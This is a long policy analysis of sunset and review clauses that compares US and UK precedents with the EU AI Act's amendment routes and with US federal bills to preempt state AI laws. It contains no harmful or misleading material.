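The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows that a law can lapse even when nearly everyone supports it. The act protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes the original ten-year sunset, which fell on 30 September 2025.

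The law lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since renewed it through short extensions in temporary funding bills. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. The bill containing it passed the House by 370 to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. Those votes were about keeping the government open, so they are weak evidence of what legislators thought of the cyber law.

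A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul chairs the committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that he won't let one through without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That demand is only loosely related to sharing data about hackers. Like the committee chairman in the example above, Paul can accept a lapse, so he can set a condition for renewal.

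The practical damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. The bigger loss may be the lack of a serious review, since the deadline has mainly produced two accidental lapses and a string of extensions. A review could consider new definitions for AI, which Daniel thinks the law needs, for instance to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035 and add definitions for AI.

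Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a more encouraging history. It lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant when the foreigners are abroad. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search the messages. The sunset clause here limits a government power, so the power's expiry is supposed to protect the people under surveillance.

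Congress created the surveillance power in 2008, and renewals have repeatedly prompted long debates about privacy, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment that would have required agencies to get a warrant to search for Americans' messages. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212, and Congress renewed the power for only two years. Without an expiry date, House leaders would have had little reason to allow that vote.

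The outcome was different at the next deadline. On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to renew Section 702 until April 2029. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill's new safeguards included monthly reviews of FBI searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The bill would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

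By then the argument was partly about President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew the choice. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* cites reporting that Congress had been close to a three-year renewal before this dispute. A last attempt to extend the power for a few weeks needed two-thirds of the House and failed, 198 to 218. The power lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since its creation.

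Surveillance continued after the lapse because a special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its March 2026 approval allows collection until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who had since become director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

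This delay has prolonged the debate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before the new Congress could meet in January and write "a very different 702", according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). Campaigners want to wait for the same reason. More than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill and other must-pass legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reported. If leaders attached it to the defence bill, members could reject warrantless searches only by rejecting the defence bill too. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the question as unresolved in mid-November.

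The deadline has thus brought Congress close to changing the power, although a dispute over one appointment caused the lapse. It has also meant that supporters of the programme need votes from opponents of warrantless searches, which would rarely happen under a permanent law.

### Renewal by large majorities

The UK's Coronavirus Act had the most frequent deadlines of any of these laws, but they probably had the least effect. Parliament passed the Act within a week in March 2020. Most of its temporary powers were to expire after two years, and every six months ministers had to ask the House of Commons whether those powers should continue. If MPs voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them.

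MPs agreed to keep the temporary powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021. The large majorities may mean that most MPs thought the powers were necessary. But each motion covered the powers as a package, which made it hard to express a narrower view. An MP who objected only to the power to detain people who might be infectious, for example, couldn't vote to end that power alone.

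The votes also didn't cover England's lockdown rules, which the public cared about most. Ministers had made those rules under a 1984 public health law, so a vote against the Coronavirus Act would not have lifted them. Parliament's renewals were routine, but ministers did drop some powers early, and regularly having to justify the rest may have encouraged them to.

### Conditions for a real review

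These cases are few and famous, so they can't prove what makes a sunset clause work. They point fairly consistently to some features, but not to the length of the term. Legislators deliberately let the weapons ban lapse after ten years, and the cyber law lapsed by accident after the same term. In Britain, votes every six months changed little.

Preparation seems to matter a lot. In Texas, staff examine an agency and publish their findings before legislators decide, and the state spreads its reviews over twelve years. Many other states set up reviews but did not think the results were worth the effort. Frazier would have universities evaluate AI laws against criteria set in advance, which might spread the work, but legislators would still have to read the results.

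It also helps if legislators can vote on the disputed part separately. In the tied vote of 2024, every member of the House could vote on the single question of whether agencies should need a warrant. Legislators had to accept or reject the British motions and the American funding bills as a whole, and few will shut down a government over one clause.

Someone also has to be able to bring the renewal to a vote. A single chairman has held up renewal of the cyber law, and the House avoided voting on renewal of the weapons ban. Kennedy's mechanism, which would send proposals to the floor automatically, would have dealt with both problems. It would suit AI restrictions whether they expire or continue by default, because it guarantees a decision and neither side can win by stalling.

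The consequences of a lapse affect how carefully legislators can deliberate. Texas needed a medical board, so it renewed the board in a hurry. Section 702 had a grace period of about nine months, and the argument about warrants has continued through it. Lawmakers could give an AI limit a similar grace period, keeping the old rule in force while they negotiate. The limit would then survive a shutdown or a dispute over an appointment, and its opponents would still know when they could next contest it.

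## How can the European Union's AI Act be reviewed and changed?

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has no expiry date. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. To change its text, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose an amendment. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must then both pass it. Members of Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal but can't normally introduce one themselves. However, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the law on a timetable, and Article 97 lets it change certain details without new legislation.

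### The timetable of reviews

Article 112 is a review clause, so the Act stays in force whatever the Commission concludes. The European Commission's *Article 112*, from its online edition of the Act, gives these deadlines:

| First deadline | What the Commission must examine | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly from the Act's entry into force | Whether to change the list of bans or the list of high-risk uses | Every year while the Commission's delegated powers last |
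| 2 August 2028 | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, change the transparency rules or strengthen supervision | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, has enough power and resources | Once |
| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether voluntary codes of conduct work | Every three years |
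| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years | Once |

The Commission must publish its report on the whole Act and attach a proposed amendment "where appropriate". It has to take the views of Parliament and the Council into account, but it decides what is appropriate.

The first annual review reached the other EU institutions on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials prepared it by asking national governments for input, holding a six-week public consultation in summer 2025, and sorting 3,791 AI incidents from a database that relies mostly on press coverage.

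The consultation drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Another 138 people answered as individuals, but many of them were AI providers, academics or other experts. Slightly over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so the results are weak evidence that the other respondents were satisfied.

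Most governments thought it was too early to change anything, because the authorities had not yet begun enforcing the bans and the high-risk duties did not yet apply. The Commission flagged several uses for further monitoring, including therapy chatbots, emotion recognition in migration and AI in debt collection. It found one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The review did not prompt the change that closed this gap, because Parliament and the Council had already agreed to make it in the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act.

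### What the Commission can change itself

Under Article 97, the Commission can change parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can add, modify or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas already listed in the Act. It can also change the documents that developers must keep, some testing procedures, the thresholds for general-purpose models, and the conditions under which a system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the duties for high-risk systems.

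The Commission can add a high-risk use to the list only if it finds the use at least as dangerous as those already there. Public concern alone doesn't meet that test. It can remove a use only if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that overall protection won't fall. The Commission can't create a new area or a new ban itself, because those need legislation.

The Omnibus gave the Commission a power that mainly loosens companies' duties. By August 2027 it must specify where companies can skip some of the Act's requirements because other product safety laws protect people equally well. The overall level of protection must stay the same, but the Commission is the first to judge whether it does.

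Most of the Commission's delegated powers last five years from 1 August 2024. The newer ones run from 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before each period ends. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, which would need a vote to continue, the power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends.

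Either institution can also revoke a power at any time. The Commission can then no longer make new rules under that power, but its earlier rules stay in force.

### Moving the compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to make it "reflect the state of the art".

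This wording could justify lowering the threshold, because a fixed threshold protects less as training becomes more efficient. It could also justify raising the threshold if far more developers can afford 10^25 operations, since the threshold would then no longer pick out the most advanced models.

Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26. It would take these steps:

1. The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from the member states and normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
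2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can block the act but can't rewrite it. Under the EU treaties an objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament, 361 out of 720, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer fall under the presumption, although the Commission could still designate the model individually.

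In step 3, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting with the Commission, so opponents may need more votes to block a delegated act than to defeat an ordinary law.

The pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this to reduce the burden on their companies (reported in Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked for a threshold of 10^26.

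The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

The Commission calls the Act "future-proof", but studies of compute thresholds give reasons to doubt that a fixed number can be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. It finds that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 models a year. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues more broadly that the relationship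 between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If she is right, the Commission could keep updating the number and still miss dangerous models. The Act lets the Commission respond to both criticisms, since it can change the other indicators of a model's abilities as well as the threshold. But it can leave the threshold alone for as long as it judges a change unnecessary.

### The first large revision

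The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk duties were due to begin. It wanted most of them to begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law has fixed dates, so the Commission can't bring the duties forward or delay them by deciding when the standards are ready.

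In the summer 2025 consultation, the Commission asked how to implement the high-risk rules. That autumn it also ran a four-week call for evidence on simplifying EU digital law, which covered AI, data, cookies and cybersecurity. Several official bodies, including the EU's data protection authorities, then gave opinions on the proposal. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local governments, delivered its opinion on 7 May 2026, the same day negotiators reached a deal.

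The governments' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. Parliament passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

Support in Parliament had fallen by 146 votes since March. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions, and the Left group cast 31 of the 57 votes against, according to the group results in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026) writes in *AI Omnibus* that a comfortable majority hid growing political divisions.

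The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these dates:

| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
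| Ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The bans cover systems built for these purposes, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

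The new bans show how the public can influence the Act outside its formal reviews. Respondents to the 2025 consultation had complained about AI-generated nude images, but the Commission's November proposal contained no ban. Then users of xAI's chatbot Grok spread sexualised images of real people, and legislators agreed to a ban within months. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) connects the ban to public anger over the Grok images.

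For some systems, the delay will amount to a lasting exemption. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

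### Repair or retreat

Defenders of the Omnibus can say that the legislature corrected an unworkable law. The Act describes the results companies must achieve, while technical standards are supposed to tell them how. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026), argued that the delay was necessary because companies didn't have enough guidance. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*.

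Critics think companies are undoing a public mandate before anyone has tried the rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause", but four months later the Commission proposed a delay. Shortly before that proposal, 127 civil society groups and trade unions signed a letter calling the Commission's planned changes to digital law the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

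The missing standards are a good reason for moving the dates, but they don't explain some of the other changes. For example, companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The legislators cited the burden on smaller companies. Companies had also asked for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus left those duties in place.

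The delay is a problem for anyone who relies on such a law. Public bodies failed to prepare for the duties, and that failure became the reason to postpone them, without anyone having to win a vote against the high-risk rules. The fixed dates make another delay harder, because it would need another law.

The 2024 election also complicates the claim that the Omnibus betrayed a mandate. Parliament passed the original Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and voters elected a new Parliament that June. If a restriction must be open to revision to be legitimate, the new members were entitled to revise this one. But few voters could have known that they would, because the Commission proposed the Omnibus more than a year after the election.

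### What a citizen can do

The most ambitious option is a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition asking the Commission to propose a law. Organisers need a million signatures within twelve months, with minimum numbers in at least seven of the 27 member states. If they succeed, the Commission must meet them and give a reasoned reply within six months, and Parliament holds a hearing. The Commission can still decline to propose a law, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019.

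In 2021 a coalition of civil society groups started a citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. It fell far short of a million signatures. The Act later restricted live facial recognition by police, with exceptions. The signatures probably weren't decisive, because the Commission had proposed restrictions within a few months of the campaign's start.

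A successful initiative can achieve part of what its supporters want. In 2017, more than a million people asked the EU to ban the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission refused to propose a ban but proposed a law giving the public access to the safety studies that companies submit for food and farming products. The EU adopted that law in 2019. Opponents of an AI restriction might similarly win access to the evidence behind it even if they can't change the restriction.

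Anyone living in the EU can petition the European Parliament about a matter that affects them directly, and its petitions committee can question the Commission or hold a hearing. They can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration by EU bodies but can't overrule a law. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found procedural shortcomings in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability. Parliament still approved that omnibus the next month.

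Anyone can also report a suspected breach to the authorities through the Act's own complaints procedure. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have allowed the AI Office to use its investigative powers in response to such a complaint. The procedure helps someone who wants the existing rules enforced, but it gives no way to argue that the rules are too weak or too strict.

Courts can strike down a rule, but most citizens can't challenge an EU law directly in the EU's courts. They have to show that it concerns them "directly and individually". Since 1963 the Court of Justice has interpreted this to mean that the law must affect them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In 2021 it turned away families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji who argued that EU climate laws were too weak. The Court held that they had no right to sue, even though climate change affected each family differently.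 People who think the AI Act protects them too little would face the same obstacle, because they would be complaining about a danger they share with everyone else.

The test is easier to meet for delegated acts that take effect without further measures, because a challenger needs to show only direct concern. If a lower compute threshold brought a developer under the Act, the developer might meet this test. A resident worried about a higher threshold probably couldn't, because the change would alter the developer's legal duties and not the resident's.

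People can avoid the standing rule by going through national courts. Someone with a case there can argue that an EU law is invalid, and if the judge takes the argument seriously, the Court of Justice decides. An Irish civil liberties group and more than 11,000 Austrian residents did this to challenge a 2006 law that made phone and internet companies store customers' data, and the Court struck down the law in 2014. A rejected job applicant might do the same in 2027, arguing that the Omnibus unlawfully postponed her protection, although the Court usually gives legislators wide discretion over such choices. A court in Sofia has already referred questions about the AI Act in a dispute over a phone company's automated billing, but they concern the Act's meaning, not its validity.

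### The five questions applied to the Act

| Question | Amending the Act | Changing a detail by delegated act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start a change? | The Commission | The Commission |
| When? | At any time, with a full review due by August 2029 | At any time while the power lasts |
| How much support does it need? | Normally a majority of votes cast in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | None in advance, but Parliament or the Council can block it |
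| What happens if nobody acts? | The Act continues, and postponed duties begin on their fixed dates | The current detail stays and the Commission's power renews itself |
| What can challengers learn? | Proposals, members' recorded votes and the main review reports, but little of the closed negotiations | Usually the draft, for four weeks |

The most important point for citizens is that every route to changing the Act's text goes through the Commission. Pressure on national governments and members of the European Parliament can still help, as the new bans show, but it works best when a proposal is already open for amendment.

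The next good opportunity to change the Act will probably come in 2029. The report on the whole Act is due that August, a few weeks after a newly elected Parliament first meets, so citizens could make changes to the Act an election issue. The Commission's main delegated powers also come up for renewal around then, but the deadline for opposing renewal is around the start of May, before the election expected in June. Unless the outgoing Parliament or the Council objects by then, the powers will continue for another five years, and the new Parliament will need 361 votes to revoke them.

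## Which US legislatures can revise AI restrictions, and when?

In the United States, Congress and all fifty state legislatures can write rules for the same AI developer, whereas every change to the text of the EU's AI Act has to start with the European Commission. Since 2025, Congress and the state legislatures have been fighting over which of them should have the power to write those rules. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Displacing state or local law in these ways is called preemption.

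Preemption determines which voters can get a restriction changed. An Illinois resident who thinks annual audits of frontier developers are too infrequent currently needs a majority in each house of the Illinois legislature and the governor's signature. If Congress reserved audit rules to itself, she would need 218 votes in the House, usually 60 in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. A company that wanted fewer audits would also have to go to Congress.

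Congress can instead displace only the weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force, which is known as floor preemption.

| Federal law on the subject | Who could tighten the rule in Illinois? | Who could loosen it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Illinois | Illinois |
| Full preemption | Congress | Congress |
| Floor preemption | Illinois or Congress | Illinois, but only down to the federal minimum, which Congress sets |

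Floor preemption favours people who want stricter limits, because they can win in either place, while their opponents may have to win in both.

One argument for a single national rule is democratic. Developers are unlikely to train a different model for each state, so a California law can change what people in Texas get to use, even though Texans can't vote there. Congress is the only legislature that voters in every state elect. But it has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, so giving it sole control could mean that nobody revises the rules.

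### From a moratorium to a bill

Congress first came close to preempting state AI laws in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on them in May as part of a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

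President Trump declared that November that the country must have "one Federal Standard", and in December he signed the executive order against state AI laws. In it, he threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding and directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. The White House published its proposal in March 2026, and lawmakers in states with their own AI laws criticised it (Bloomberg Government, *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*, 2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will require support from both parties, even with the whole federal government involved.

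Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to preempt state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed her. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would displace state laws in exchange for federal rules requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors twice a year.

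Software industry trade groups supported the draft. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, defended it as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). But the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026), so the division was more between levels of government than between parties.

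Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group wants states to be free to respond to harms that Congress hasn't addressed. The opposing argument, that state laws create a patchwork of different rules, was fairly weak in 2026 because the three main state laws on frontier developers had a lot in common and the draft borrowed from them. It would become stronger if many more states passed conflicting rules.

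It was also unclear which state laws the draft would displace. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois' law would survive. Trahan's office is better placed to know what the draft was meant to do, but the wording left room for disagreement. The draft barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model and protected laws on what happens at or after release. A state rule that makes a developer publish a risk report when it releases a model could arguably fall into either category.

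### Three clauses, one date

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains three sunset clauses: one for the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, one for the audits, and one for the preemption. Each would take effect three years after enactment unless Congress renews that section. The Commerce Department's power to write rules on safety plans and incident reports would expire at the same time. The protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law has no expiry date.

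If Congress had done nothing, the draft's preemption of state law and its audits would both have ended after three years. The sponsors' summary of the draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions only the sunset on preemption, so a reader who relied on it would have thought that the audits continued after states regained their powers.

If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, it would have required the first audit within a year and another every six months. Each large developer would have had about four audits before the clauses took effect on 1 January 2030. In November 2028, voters would have elected the members of Congress who would decide on renewal, so AI audits could have been an issue in that campaign.

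If Congress let all three sections lapse, the state laws would probably come back into force automatically. American courts have generally treated a preempted state law as suspended, not repealed. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886) that Louisiana's old insolvency law applied again, without a new vote, after Congress repealed a national bankruptcy law in 1878. A developer might argue that the state AI laws are different because the draft said no state could "continue in effect" a law on model development. But it seems unlikely that a clause meant to return power to the states would require them to pass the same laws again.

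States without a law would have had nothing to revive. The draft would have stopped them from passing one for three years, and some would have had to wait longer. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. If the freeze had lapsed in January 2030, Texas would have had to wait until January 2031, four years in all, unless the governor called the legislature back early.

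It's hard to say in advance who would have gained from a lapse. A developer would lose its protection from state rules but escape the federal audits. If strong state laws were about to take effect again, it would have good reason to want a renewal and might accept stricter audits to get one. If those laws were weak or out of date, it could let the federal law lapse. This matches Oh's finding that renewal depends on the permanent policy that applies when a temporary law expires, which here would be state law. The draft would have prevented states from improving their laws, so the longer the freeze lasted, the weaker those laws would become and the less developers would have to fear from a lapse.

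Because the clauses were separate, Congress could also have renewed preemption and dropped the audits, or the reverse. A single clause covering all three sections would have protected the bargain a little better, although a later Congress can always separate the sections.

### How long is three years?

A common objection to the draft was that three years is a very long time in AI. The state legislators similarly warned in their June letter that a freeze would constrain them while the technology advanced quickly.

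AI models could become far more capable before a three-year law expires. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If the best model could do one working day's worth of work when the law passed, the best model at its expiry could do 512 working days' worth, or roughly two years of a person's work.

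The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Growth over three years is about 35-fold if the doubling time is seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, and about 5,000-fold if it is 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks to test with, so it can't yet confirm that the fastest trend is continuing. The usual measure counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which isn't reliable enough for a lot of real work. A model that can work 512 times longer also isn't necessarily 512 times as useful or dangerous.

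Even 35-fold growth would make a rule from 2027 look dated by 2030. Congress could have amended the draft at any time, and the Commerce Department could have updated some of its rules, so this isn't a decisive objection to the draft. It is a stronger objection to relying on those two bodies alone, because no state could have acted in their place if both were slow. It is also a much stronger objection to a preemption clause that never expires.

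### The FRONTIER Act has no such date

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into several bills because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Most of it went to the Science Committee, which approved eleven bills in July. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they said the act would set a uniform national standard and "prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

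Press reports have sometimes confused the draft with the bill. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the draft's three-year preemption as if it were still being proposed alongside the new bill. The preemption in Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no expiry date. The sponsors' summary lists no expiry date for the bill's standing duties either. The only time limits it mentions are for emergency orders, which lapse after 45 or 90 days.

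Under the June draft, people who wanted their state to regain its powers could wait three years and block a renewal, but under the FRONTIER Act they would have to get a repeal through both houses and past the president. The federal audits would also be permanent, which is an advantage for people who want audits and doubt that Congress would renew them.

Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the draft did. It bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The local votes on data centers would also stand, because they fall outside the three areas.

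Because of the word "new", a state could read the FRONTIER Act as sparing state laws passed before it, whereas the June draft clearly covered laws already in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, so the sponsors evidently meant it to cover existing laws. The bill doesn't define "new", so a court might have to settle the question.

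Another problem is that the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Under the bill, she would have to review the threshold at least every two years, but only to decide whether "an increase is warranted". She would also have to consider advances in training efficiency, even though those are mainly a reason to lower the threshold.

If the official raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model used 5 × 10^26 would no longer have to report incidents to the federal government. A state couldn't impose its own requirement instead, because Section 9 bars new state rules on reporting incidents that involve any "AI model", whatever its size. A court might read this more narrowly, since the paragraph's heading refers to "frontier AI". On the plain wording, though, one official could remove a developer's duty to report, and only Congress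 could restore it.

Section 9 may also leave room for much harsher state rules, such as a flat ban on training models above 10^27 operations. Such a ban doesn't involve disclosure, audits or incident reports, so it doesn't obviously fall within the three areas. It would be odd if Illinois could try to ban a model but could no longer require a yearly audit of it. The June draft would have blocked such a ban. Under Section 9, a developer could still argue that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme or burdens trade between states, and might well win.

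States would still help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. Voters who wanted tougher enforcement could elect a more aggressive attorney general, but doing so wouldn't change the rules themselves.

### Who reviews the state laws?

The state laws that Section 9 would displace give the public limited and quite different opportunities to influence them.

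California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains the clearest requirement to review the law itself. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still right. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass an amendment to change the definitions. Unlike the federal Under Secretary, the department can recommend covering more developers as well as fewer. It must take input from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, but the law doesn't provide for a general public comment period. Residents who disagree with the recommendations can lobby their legislators.

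Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, another California bill, in 2025. In its original version, the attorney general would license independent private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. The organisations would report every year to the legislature and the attorney general on the risks they saw and on gaps in testing for them. An organisation could lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act contain nearly the same condition for their own auditors. This condition keeps the testing up to date, but it doesn't give residents a way to argue that the standard itself is too strict or too lax.

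New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, report every year and be able to write rules. New York agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments from anyone for at least 60 days. Changing the law's main duties takes a vote of the legislature.

Illinois' SB 315 mainly provides for checks on companies. Its yearly audits will examine what each developer does, not whether the law sets the right limits. But people campaigning to amend the act could use the published audit reports and the public's incident reports as evidence.

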